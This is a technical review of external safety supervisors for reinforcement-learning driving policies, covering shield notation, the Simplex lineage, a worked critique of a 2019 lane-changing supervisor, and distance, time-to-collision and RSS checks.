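# External safety supervisors for learned driving policies

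## What a safety supervisor is and where it sits

A safety supervisor is a software module that sits between a learned driving policy and the car. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the car's observations into a proposed action, such as moving to the left lane. The supervisor checks the proposal against the current traffic situation and passes it, labels it unsafe, blocks it or replaces it. It does not need information about how the policy produced the proposal. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of control methods that learn from data, includes this independence in its description of such modules.

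One argument for a separate module is that the driving policy itself is hard to check. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that verifying a policy in advance would require an engineer to determine every traffic situation that could occur, check the policy in each, and start again after every update. Checking one proposed action in the car's current situation takes far less work.

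Papers call supervisors shields, safety filters, safety layers, safety cages or action governors, and some control engineers use the term runtime assurance. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that tries to unify these approaches under one theory, attributes part of the confusion to separate research communities that use different terms and have occasionally reinvented each other's ideas.

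### Learning to drive by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and collecting scores. For example, *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated car to change lanes on a highway. The state describes the situation. Here it records, for each nearby vehicle, whether the car can observe it, its lengthwise and sideways distance, and its speed relative to the car. The action is one of five commands (left, right, accelerate, decelerate, keep speed). After each action the program receives a reward, here a weighted sum of a collision term (−1 for a crash, 0 otherwise), a speed term that rises to 1 as the car nears a set maximum, and a lane term that equals 1 in the goal lane and shrinks with each lane the car is away from it.

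The policy maps states to actions. Training adjusts it to increase the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward t steps away is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An untrained policy has to learn even that swerving into a lorry should be avoided, and it learns through exploration, which means trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. Random exploration inherently contradicts any guarantee of safety, as Krasowski notes, so researchers have trained and tested such policies mainly in simulation. A supervisor can be useful both during training and later on the road.

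### What the policy proposes: manoeuvre, trajectory or steering angle

A supervisor can inspect only what the policy outputs, which varies between policies. In Huang and colleagues' work, the five commands are manoeuvres. The command "left" doesn't specify how sharply the car turns or how long the lane change takes, because a lower-level controller sets both. With only five commands, a supervisor can test all of them at each step, but its verdict holds only if the lower-level controller carries out the manoeuvre roughly as the supervisor assumed.

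Other policies propose a trajectory, which is a path that specifies where the car will be at each moment. This is the easiest form to inspect because the supervisor can compare the planned positions with where other vehicles might be at the same times. Hsu and colleagues describe a method called reachability-based trajectory design, which calculates in advance how far a robot could stray from each trajectory in a family. While the robot is moving, the method discards every trajectory on which the robot could not stop without a collision.

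At the lowest level, the policy sets the steering angle and the pedals directly. *SEO* (2023), a framework for saving energy in neural controllers, gives the example of a shield that takes the distance and direction of an obstacle and corrects the steering angle where necessary. At this level, no lower-level planner can reinterpret the command. But if a steering angle lasts a tenth of a second, a car at city speed moves only a metre or two in that time, and the angle gives almost no information about the next three seconds. The supervisor therefore has to assume what the car does next, for instance that it brakes from then on. As a result, the term "safety check" may refer to quite different checks in different papers.

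### The loop and its notation

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) divides an automated vehicle into four modules: localization, perception, planning and control. A learned policy handles planning, or both planning and control. In each control cycle, localization and perception estimate the state from the sensors, and the policy proposes an action. The supervisor checks whether the action is safe in that state and intervenes if the check fails. The vehicle controller turns the resulting action into steering, throttle and braking. The sensors then deliver a new observation, accompanied during training by a reward. Hess and colleagues stress that errors in any of the four modules affect whether an action is safe, although their own analysis assumes a perfectly measured state. A real supervisor that relies on the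 car's perception module is also affected by that module's errors.

The notation for the check comes from Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Write s for the state and a for the proposed action. The check φ(s, a) equals 1 if it has verified the action as safe in that state, and 0 otherwise. The approved actions in a state form the set Aφ(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}. The replacement function ψ(s) returns an action from that set. A supervisor that replaces rejected actions therefore sends the car

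- a, if φ(s, a) = 1;
- ψ(s), if φ(s, a) = 0.

Hsu and colleagues use φ for the whole filter, meaning the check and the intervention together.

The check has to establish that a car will still be able to avoid a collision after the proposed action. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary queue 41 metres ahead and can brake at no more than 5 m/s², the limit Hess and colleagues use in one of their examples. Full braking takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the car can still stop with a metre to spare. Suppose the policy then proposes to keep speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave the car 39 metres from the queue, where even full braking would end in a collision at about 3 m/s. The check therefore rejects keeping speed, φ(s, keep speed) = 0, and accepts full braking, φ(s, full braking) = 1, so ψ(s) can return full braking.

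The check must therefore look past the next state. Under Krasowski and colleagues' definition, an action passes only if every state it could lead to is acceptable and offers at least one approved action. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and they use "safe set" for the states from which the car can remain safe. The safe set excludes some collision-free states, such as that of the car at 39 metres, which has not collided but can no longer remain safe.

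A zero means that the check could not confirm that the action is safe, even though it may be. Krasowski and colleagues require that the check never pass an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. They can guarantee this only where a model covers everything relevant that the car and its surroundings might do. Many checks return the same 0 or 1 without this guarantee. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write the usual check as a safety margin Δ(s, a) that must exceed a threshold Δmin. The margin may come from a proof, a rule about following distance or a neural network's estimate of risk, and the resulting 1 looks the same in all three cases.

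### The parts of a supervisor and its possible outputs

Hsu and colleagues split every supervisor into a monitor, a fallback and an intervention rule. The monitor computes φ. The fallback is a manoeuvre or controller meant to keep the car safe, such as braking in the lane. The intervention rule determines what happens to the proposed action after the monitor returns its result. Guidance on functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with hazards from control systems, uses nearly the same division. Hess and colleagues reproduce a scheme from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 that has a monitoring component, a "backup decision system" and an intervention component that selects which output reaches the machine.

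The monitor and the fallback depend on each other more than the diagram suggests. In the queue example, the monitor tested whether full braking would still work after the proposed action. If the fallback were a gentler controller that brakes at 2.5 m/s², stopping would take 80 metres, and the supervisor would have to step in at twice the distance. A supervisor with a weak fallback therefore interrupts often. Hsu and colleagues argue that one can view every safety filter as relying on some fallback, even if its designers never wrote one down. The car may never use the fallback, but it must still be able to after each approved action.

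The supervisor's output takes one of three forms. A label sends the verdict to a log, a human or the training algorithm, and the car carries out the action regardless. A veto blocks the action, and something else must choose another. In the simplest case, the policy itself chooses from Aφ(s) (masking). A replacement supplies the new action directly, either through ψ(s) or by moving the proposed action to the nearest one that passes (projection). Because a label alone doesn't stop the action, a system that "detects unsafe actions" may not prevent them.

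The supervisor can run on the same chip as the neural network, in a separate, isolated domain. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two such domains. The network runs under an ordinary operating system in one, while the monitor, the backup controller, and the software for the sensors and motors run in the other, which is trusted. The trusted domain can also take control after failures unrelated to bad driving decisions, such as when the network delivers its output too late or an attacker gets into its operating system.

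### Why not train the policy to be safe?

An alternative is to build safety into the training, most simply by adding a penalty to the reward, like the −1 for a collision above. Krasowski and colleagues list several ways this can fail. A designer can overlook a detail and write a reward that the policy maximises by behaving unsafely. Even with a correct reward, the policy can fail in situations unlike those it trained on. The relative size of the penalties also causes problems. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) discusses the common practice of penalising a collision heavily and a traffic violation lightly. A car trained this way may leave the road to incur the smaller penalty, and never learn how to avoid the collision.

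Constrained training keeps safety apart from the reward. Each step also produces a cost c, and the algorithm solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where E denotes the average over many drives and d is the permitted cost. Huang and colleagues define the cost through time headway, the time the car would need to cover the gap to a neighbouring vehicle. With a threshold of two seconds, a car that follows 20 metres behind another at 20 m/s keeps half the required headway and incurs a cost of 0.5. The weak point is the E. A policy can meet the limit with many drives at ample distance and one that is far too close. It also has to learn which actions are costly, and Huang and colleagues observe that constrained training does not necessarily prevent individual hazardous actions early on, before the algorithm has reliable estimates.

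These methods do have the advantage of needing no explicit model of the car or the traffic, because the policy learns about safety from experience. An external supervisor needs some definition of "unsafe" from the start. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such definitions are often complex and context-dependent, and can restrict exploration and hinder the policy's improvement. An overly cautious definition also makes the car drive poorly. Hsu and colleagues recall early prototype cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

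Another objection is that supervisors can hinder learning. When a supervisor overrides the policy, the executed action no longer depends on what the policy proposed, and Cao and colleagues argue that the policy then gets little information about how to avoid the next override. Huang and colleagues add that a policy under frequent intervention may come to depend on the external controller. In theory, a perfect supervisor would block only actions that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that a policy with such a supervisor could ignore safety altogether and still reach the best performance that safety allows, but they say nobody can compute one for most robots of practical interest.

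Many researchers therefore combine the two. Huang and colleagues trained their policy under a cost constraint while a second policy, the teacher, took over whenever the safety cost crossed a threshold. Compared with a standard constrained method, this reduced the crash rate by 75% and raised average speed by 6.9%. The result supports the combination but doesn't guarantee safety, because the teacher is also a learned policy.

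### From factory software to learned drivers

The basic design is older than deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to let factories and defence systems upgrade their control software without shutting down. The usual protection against failures was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. But if engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails.

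The Simplex architecture, proposed by Sha and colleagues, keeps a simple, trusted safety controller alongside a complex new one. The new controller runs the physical system while that system stays within specified limits, and the trusted controller takes over when it does not. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if they introduced bugs, and report that the control could improve but not get worse.

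A neural network fits the role of the complex controller well. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses one in this role, and the verified controller takes over when the network's action would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the verified controller could no longer guarantee safety. Control can later return to the network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses the same two-way switch for a learned controller that follows a path.

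The term "shield" came to reinforcement learning from earlier work by Bloem and others on attaching an enforcing module to a system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to a learning agent. They compute the shield in advance from logical rules and a coarse model of the environment. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after the agent and correct only the unsafe actions it chooses. They illustrate the problem with a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge.

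Supervisors for learned driving policies followed, starting in about 2018. Krasowski's thesis contains two later ones, for lane changing and for urban driving. Traffic is a harder setting than a bench pendulum because the harmful states change over time. Hess and colleagues identify computing a safe set in such a changing environment as a central difficulty. In lane changing, this difficulty arises at every step, since a gap that is open when the policy proposes moving left may have closed before the car gets there.

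## One supervisor step by step: a lane-changing agent

*Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a supervisor for a simulated car that learns to drive on a two-lane road among slower cars. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2020 American Control Conference and is a historical example, not current practice. It is unusually explicit, with the full algorithm and a table of parameters, so a reader can follow one proposed action through the supervisor and check whether the numbers are consistent.

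The design builds on a safety check that Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, researchers at Ford, added to a highway-driving policy in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Chen and colleagues objected that the other cars in such studies were oversimplified and did not interact with the learning car, so they gave their supervisor a model of how human drivers decide to change lanes.

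### The road, the cars and the reward

The experiment runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a 400-metre road with three cars. A slow car travels at its driver's preferred speed of 5.56 m/s (20 km/h). A second car, the follower, is stuck behind it at the same speed, but its driver prefers 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) and so has a reason to pull into the other lane. The learning car approaches in that lane, 10 metres behind the follower. Every drive starts from the same positions and ends when the learning car crashes or reaches the end of the road.

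The policy receives twelve numbers. Eight are the distances and relative speeds of the nearest cars ahead and behind in each lane, and the other four are the car's own sideways position, speed, steering angle and throttle. The policy chooses one of five commands: move left or right at 1.8 m/s, accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s², or hold speed. Ordinary feedback controllers turn the command into steering and throttle.

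The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

r = 2000·r_s + 10·r_v + 3·r_c + 15·r_h.

The collision term r_s is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The speed term r_v rises from 0 at 5.56 m/s to 1 at 12.5 m/s, then falls back to 0 at 16.67 m/s. The lane term r_c is −1 when the car is half a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The headway term r_h is −1 when the car ahead in the same lane is less than 18 metres away, or when the gap divided by the speed difference is less than two seconds.

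### Predicting whether the other driver pulls out

The supervisor needs to know whether the follower will change lanes. Chen and colleagues predict this with regret theory, an account from behavioural economics in which people choose partly by how much they expect to regret each outcome. In their version, the driver weighs the time lost behind the slow car against the threat of a collision, which grows with the square of the approaching car's speed. The driver judges the chance of a safe lane change from the time to collision,

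t = d / (v_f − v_c),

where d is the gap to the approaching car, v_f is that car's speed and v_c is the driver's own. A time above 3.52 seconds counts as certain success, and a shorter one as proportionally less likely. Two more functions distort the probabilities and costs in the way psychologists have observed in people. The driver changes lanes if the result favours it.

With the published parameters, these formulas imply that when the learning car approaches at 12.5 m/s, the simulated follower pulls out only if the gap exceeds about 17 metres. Every drive begins with a 10-metre gap, at which the follower pulls out only if the learning car is travelling below roughly 10 m/s.

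Chen and colleagues fitted the parameters to one person's lane-changing decisions in a driving simulator. The fitted model reproduced only 83.33% of the decisions used to fit it. They call this a pilot study and assume that all drivers are alike.

None of these errors can affect the experiment, because the simulated drivers decide with the same model that the supervisor uses to predict their choices. As long as both work from the same speeds and distances, the supervisor always predicts the other driver's choice correctly. On a real road, it would at best have been right about as often as the model was.

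### From the proposed action to the executed one

Once the policy has proposed an action, the supervisor projects the cars 0.7 seconds into the future in seven steps of Δt = 0.1 s. For the learning car it assumes that the proposed action continues throughout:

- v(t+1) = v(t) + a·Δt for the speed,
- x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t)·Δt for the position along the road,
- y(t+1) = y(t) + v_y·Δt for the sideways position.

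(Chen and colleagues' paper misprints the last equation, adding a distance to a speed on the right-hand side. Nageshrao and colleagues give the correct form.) The other cars keep their current speed and change lanes only when the regret model predicts they will. If the learning car is within 18 metres of another car at any step, or about four car lengths, the supervisor counts this as a predicted collision and labels the action unsafe.

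The supervisor then replaces the action by fixed rules:

- If the unsafe action is a lane change, the car stays in its lane.
- If the unsafe action is to speed up, the car slows down.
- If the action would take the car off the road, the car performs a default action such as lane keeping.

Unlike ψ(s) in the previous section, the replacement here depends on the action the supervisor rejected, and the rules don't ensure that the replacement would pass the check.

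### What the policy learns from a rejected action

The policy learns from records, or learning tuples, that each contain a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The algorithm keeps them in a buffer and at each step draws 256 at random to adjust a neural network Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s. For an ordinary tuple, the estimate moves towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a*),

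where s′ is the next state, a* is the action that currently looks best there, and γ = 0.99. A second copy of the network, updated less often, supplies the value of Q in this formula, which keeps the estimates from growing too optimistic.

After an intervention, the algorithm stores two tuples. The first, (s, a, *, r_col), contains the rejected action with a collision penalty and no next state. There is therefore no future reward to add, and the estimate for the rejected action moves towards r_col alone, as if the car had crashed. This lets the policy learn to avoid an action that the car never carried out. The second tuple records what happened after the replacement.

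Chen and colleagues do not give the value of r_col. If it equals the weight of a real collision, −2000, a rejected action ends up with a lower value than any drive without a crash, because the lane and headway penalties add up to at most 18 per step and, with γ = 0.99, their discounted sum never falls below −1800. Such a penalty would quickly teach the policy to avoid rejected actions, including those the check rejected by mistake, because a false alarm produces the same tuple as a justified rejection.

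The printed algorithm in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* doesn't quite match this description. The car executes the replacement action, a′, but the algorithm stores the outcome with a, the action originally proposed. In the text, Chen and colleagues state that they store the safe action. A programmer who followed the printed algorithm would store two contradictory tuples for a rejected lane change, one with a crash and one with the uneventful result of staying in lane.

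The algorithm also stores the collision penalty at every "termination". A drive terminates at the end of the road as well as in a crash, so the algorithm as written would penalize the car for completing the drive. Nageshrao and colleagues' earlier algorithm has neither problem, since it overwrites the proposed action with the replacement before storing it and applies the penalty only to collisions and rejected actions. The program may have handled both steps correctly, but someone rebuilding it from the paper would have to guess.

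### 129 collisions without the supervisor, none with it

Without the supervisor, 129 training drives (8.6%) ended in a collision, compared with none with it. The percentage corresponds to a total of 1,500 drives, the number in the paper's text, although the parameter table gives 1,200.

The supervised car also collected far more reward in the first 200 drives. Chen and colleagues explain that an unsupervised car often crashes early in a drive, which leaves it less experience to learn from. By about the 800th drive, the two learning curves had reached almost the same level. The researchers conclude that the supervisor had only kept the car from exploring actions that it should avoid anyway. That agreement follows partly from the setup, however, because the reward already penalises the car for being less than 18 metres behind another, the same distance the supervisor uses.

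The number of collisions the supervisor prevented is less certain than it looks in the table. Earlier in the paper, Chen and colleagues report that about 14.5% of training drives with conventional reinforcement learning ended in collisions in the two-lane test, and that 3.46% of trials still ended in collisions after the policy had converged. They don't explain why the 14.5% figure differs from 8.6%. If those two figures come from separate runs, the number of crashes varies a good deal between runs, and a single run is a poor baseline.

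Some of the unsupervised crashes are also weak evidence of what the policy had learned, because they may have resulted from random exploration. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 5% over the first 1,000 drives. If it falls at a constant rate, about a quarter of the actions in the 800th drive are still random.

Chen and colleagues write that "safety is guaranteed during training". They offer no proof, only a count of zero collisions. On a 400-metre road, 1,500 drives add up to at most 600 kilometres. Even if every drive were an independent trial, zero crashes would be compatible with a true rate of up to one crash in 500 drives, at 95% confidence. The drives were also very similar, with the same road, starting positions and two drivers.

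The comparison with 129 collisions is still good evidence that the supervisor prevents most or all crashes in this scenario. But the scenario is easy, because when the learning car travels at its target speed, the follower pulls out only if the gap is at least 17 metres, and the learning car needs just 12 metres to brake to the follower's speed. A driver who cut in at five metres or did not follow the model would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues also report no test in which the trained policy drives without the supervisor, so the result does not show whether the policy itself had become safe.

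### Whether 0.7 seconds and 18 metres are enough

With the published parameters and a lane width of 3.5 metres, the check covers only about the first third of a lane change. If the car moves sideways at a constant 1.8 m/s, it travels 1.26 metres in the 0.7 seconds checked, but the full lane change takes 1.94 seconds. Chen and colleagues do not give the lane width, so this estimate uses the width from the CARLA experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

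The 18-metre threshold can make up for the missing time. Suppose the learning car is travelling at 5.56 m/s and is about to pull out in front of a car approaching in the other lane at 12.5 m/s. The two are closing at 6.94 m/s. If the check includes cars in the target lane, it allows the lane change only when the other car is more than 22.9 metres behind (18 + 6.94 × 0.7). By the end of the lane change, that gap would have shrunk to 9.4 metres, which is tight but avoids a collision.

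If the check counts only cars in the lane where the learning car will be after 0.7 seconds, it could ignore the approaching car at first. By then, the learning car's centre would have moved only 1.26 of the 1.75 metres to the line between the lanes. The paper does not specify which version of the check the supervisor uses.

Now take the learning car at 16.67 m/s, the top of the range in which the reward pays for speed, behind a slow car at 5.56 m/s in the same lane. The gap closes at 11.11 m/s. If both cars hold their speed, the gap shrinks by 7.8 metres in 0.7 seconds, so the check first rejects holding speed at a gap of about 25.8 metres. To match the slow car's speed at 2 m/s², the learning car needs

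11.11² / (2 × 2) ≈ 30.9 metres

of gap. It is about 5 metres short, and would hit the slow car at a relative speed of roughly 4.5 m/s. This assumes that the slow car keeps its speed, that the learning car starts braking at once and can't escape into the other lane, and that the 18 metres run from bumper to bumper. If they run between the cars' centres, the real gap is shorter by about a car length.

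The same calculation at lower speeds gives better results:

| Speed of the learning car | Closing speed | Gap at which the check rejects holding speed | Gap needed to match speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m/s | 6.94 m/s | 22.9 m | 12.0 m | 10.8 m left |
| 15.56 m/s | 10 m/s | 25.0 m | 25.0 m | no gap left |
| 16.67 m/s | 11.11 m/s | 25.8 m | 30.9 m | collision at about 4.5 m/s |

At the target speed of 12.5 m/s, the supervisor steps in early enough. The margin disappears at about 15.6 m/s, and the reward does little to encourage driving that fast. This is consistent with the experiment having no collisions, but that result depends on the speeds. Harder braking would help. Nageshrao and colleagues' car can brake at 4 m/s² in an emergency, which would eliminate a closing speed of 11.11 m/s in only 15.4 metres.

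In the first row of the table, the car avoids the collision but ends up 10.8 metres behind the slow car, inside the 18-metre threshold. Neither holding speed nor braking can restore the 18-metre gap within 0.7 seconds, so the check rejects both, although the car is in no danger of hitting anything. No approved action remains in the lane, so recursive feasibility fails in an ordinary braking manoeuvre.

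*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021), by the same lead author, tests a later supervisor with several prediction horizons on cars joining a highway. Random noise in the simulated human drivers' behaviour makes the predictions imperfect. In the densest traffic, the collision rate was 0.16 without a supervisor and 0.14 with a horizon of three steps. It fell to 0.03 at six steps and to zero at seven to nine, then rose to 0.05 at twelve as prediction errors accumulated. The cars choose an action every 0.2 seconds. If each prediction step lasts as long, three steps are 0.6 seconds, close to the earlier design's 0.7 seconds, and the shortest horizon without collisions is seven steps, or 1.4 seconds. The two experiments differ in speed and traffic, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that 0.7 seconds was enough in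 2019 partly because the other drivers were so predictable.

### What a reader cannot rebuild

Some of the missing details are ordinary parameters, such as the learning car's starting speed, the value of r_col and how often the second copy of the network is updated. The starting speed matters because it determines whether the follower pulls out immediately. Other missing details concern how the supervisor works.

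**An unsafe "hold speed".** The rules cover lane changes, speeding up and leaving the road, but not holding speed behind a slower car, as in the table above. Slowing down is the obvious replacement, but Chen and colleagues do not state it. Nageshrao and colleagues give a rule based on the time to collision. The car brakes hard at two seconds or less, brakes normally between two and three seconds, and otherwise maintains speed.

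The supervisor does not check the replacement action before the car executes it. When it rejects a lane change, the car stays in its lane, even if it is catching up to a slower car ahead. The supervisor in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* projects where each alternative action would take the car and picks the one with the largest minimum distance to other cars.

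Chen and colleagues describe no fallback for when no action passes the supervisor's checks, although the braking example shows that this can easily happen. Yan and colleagues cover this case by listing the permitted actions for all sixteen combinations of their four distance checks. When all four fail, the car keeps its speed, though one can dispute that choice.

The supervisor's threshold is 18 metres, but the cars start 10 metres apart. If the threshold applies to cars in both lanes, every action is unsafe at the start of every drive, and the car could never overtake without triggering the supervisor. It more plausibly applies only to cars in the same lane. Even then, if the learning car starts below roughly 10 m/s, the model predicts that the follower will pull into its lane, 10 metres ahead. Braking instead of holding speed changes the gap by less than half a metre over 0.7 seconds, so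 neither action would pass.

**How often the supervisor intervened.** Chen and colleagues report collisions and rewards but no intervention rate. The collision count could be zero whether the policy proposed one unsafe action per drive or one in every two decisions. An intervention rate over time would also have shown whether the policy learned from its rejected actions. Nageshrao and colleagues plot this rate for their car over 30,000 drives after the initial training. When the policy continued to learn from its rejected actions, interventions became less frequent but never stopped. They suggest that interventions may persist because the network still occasionally chooses an unsafe action and because the safety rules are rigid.

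## Checking an action with distance rules, short predictions and learned risk scores

The simplest safety check uses only the distance d to the car ahead and passes an action if d exceeds a fixed minimum, d_min. The 2019 lane-changing supervisor used 18 metres. No single minimum suits every speed. At 5 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 3 metres, so an 18-metre rule would interrupt the policy constantly in slow traffic. At 30 m/s, the same car needs 112 metres to stop and covers 18 metres in 0.6 seconds.

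### Headway and time to collision

Time headway (TH), the measure behind Huang and colleagues' safety cost, adjusts the gap for speed:

TH = d / v,

where v is the car's own speed. A threshold of 1.6 seconds means 8 metres at 5 m/s and 48 metres at 30 m/s. The formula leaves out the speed of the car ahead. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 50 metres behind a stationary vehicle, has a headway of 1.67 seconds and passes, although it would need 56 metres to stop even if it braked at 8 m/s².

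Time to collision (TTC), which the simulated drivers in the previous section used to judge a lane change, divides the gap by the closing speed instead. A threshold of 2.5 seconds flags the stationary vehicle from 75 metres away, but it misses tailgating. If two cars travel at 30 m/s with five metres between them, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite.

Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, use both measures because each covers the other's blind spot. Their safety cages supervise a policy that controls the accelerator and brake on a single-lane highway. Each cage demands a minimum amount of braking, from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

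| Headway (TH) | Braking demanded | Time to collision (TTC) | Braking demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.6 s | 0 | above 2.5 s | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.6 s | 1 − 0.5·TH | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 1.25 − 0.5·TTC |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 1.5 − TH | 1.0 to 1.5 s | 2 − TTC |
| 0.5 s or less | 1 | 1.0 s or less | 1 |

The car applies the largest of the braking values from the headway cage, the time-to-collision cage and the policy. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a vehicle moving at 20 m/s, and the policy proposes braking of 0.1. The time to collision is six seconds, so that cage requires no braking. The headway is 1.2 seconds, for which the headway cage requires 0.4, so the car brakes at 0.4.

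Fixed time thresholds become less reliable at high closing speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A car that closes at speed w and starts braking when the time to collision is T has a gap of wT. At a deceleration of b it needs w²/(2b), so it avoids the collision only if

w ≤ 2bT.

The cages require full braking at one second. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², that is enough to avoid a collision at closing speeds up to 16 m/s. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the car can brake at only about 3.9 m/s², and the highest safe closing speed drops to about 8 m/s. Partial braking before that point helps, but the thresholds are the same on every surface, even though Kuutti and colleagues varied the friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.0. The cages prevented every collision during training, but the lead vehicle in those drives never went slower than 17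 m/s, so the car never approached a stationary obstacle.

Both measures also assume that the cars share a lane. For intersections, *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) divides the straight-line distance between two cars by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. This can raise false alarms. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at 10 m/s on perpendicular roads, one from 20 metres away and the other from 40. The formula gives 3.3 seconds to a collision, and two seconds later it gives 2.0. But the first car has left the crossing by the time the second arrives, and they never come closer than about 14 metres.

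### Adding a three-second prediction

The check by Nageshrao and colleagues, the Ford design on which the lane-changing supervisor builds, combines a minimum gap with the closing speed:

d − T_min·w > d_min,

with T_min = 3 seconds and d_min = 15 metres. It is equivalent to moving both cars forward three seconds at their current speeds and requiring 15 metres between them at the end. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap must therefore exceed 45 metres. Before a lane change, the supervisor applies the formula to the car ahead and to the nearest cars in front and behind in the target lane. It keeps checking during the five seconds the manoeuvre takes, and steers the car back if the condition fails.

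The policy drove on a simulated three-lane loop with up to 30 other cars and chose one of twelve actions every second. It converged after nearly 2,000 drives with the check, but without the check, training never produced a decent policy and always ended in collisions. This difference partly reflects how hard the setup was for a policy learning without a supervisor. In the two-lane experiment of the previous section, the car without a supervisor crashed in only 8.6% of its training drives.

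Within a lane, the rule applies only when the car is faster than the one ahead, so it allows the car to follow five metres behind another at the same speed. Only the reward discourages this, by penalising a headway below 1.3 seconds.

The in-lane rule also doesn't use the proposed action in its test. It tests the current gap and speed, and if the test fails, the replacement rule determines the action. For example, with a gap of 28 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the condition fails because 28 − 15 is less than 15. The time to collision is 5.6 seconds, so the replacement is "maintain speed". Read literally, the rule would impose this even if the policy had proposed to brake.

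### Simulating the proposed action

A supervisor can avoid that problem by simulating each action first, as the 2019 lane-changing supervisor did for 0.7 seconds. If dᵢ(a) is the gap after step i of k, the action passes when

dᵢ(a) > d_min for every i from 1 to k.

A short simulation of the proposed action accounts for acceleration and lane changes, which a formula based on current speeds cannot. Its weak points are the horizon and the model of the other drivers. If the simulation only continues the proposed action for H seconds, a car travelling at speed v detects a stationary obstacle about v·H away. With braking deceleration b, it can still stop only if H is at least v/(2b), which is 3.1 seconds at 25 m/s and 4 m/s². *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), which describes a planner that revises its own proposals, similarly notes that a warning covering only the next planning step may come too late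 for the car to brake. Its collision predictor therefore evaluates each proposed motion over several steps.

A longer horizon depends more on the model of the other drivers. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, tried to learn that model from data. They kept the Ford gap rule and added a recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes sequences. They first trained a policy without this network, recorded how it drove, and used the recordings to train the network to predict the next k states from past states and actions. While the final policy trained, the algorithm applied the gap rule to each predicted state and gave the policy a large penalty if any state broke the rule. The car had already carried out the action by then, so in the terms used here the learned part only labels actions, whereas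 the gap rule replaces them.

After 3,500 training drives, Baheri and colleagues ran 3,000 evaluations with 6 to 24 other cars. The policy with both parts had significantly fewer collisions than the policy with the gap rule alone, but neither avoided all collisions, even in a simulator with simple vehicle dynamics. The paper does not give a value for k, which determines how far ahead the network looked.

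### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Instead of predicting what the car ahead will do, a supervisor can assume the worst within stated limits. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes this approach. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Its following-distance rule imagines that the leader suddenly brakes hard, while the follower takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment. The minimum safe gap is

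d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)},

where

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a_acc is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- b_min is the least braking the rear car must apply after that;
- b_max is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

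The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it brakes. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the fourth is the front car's.

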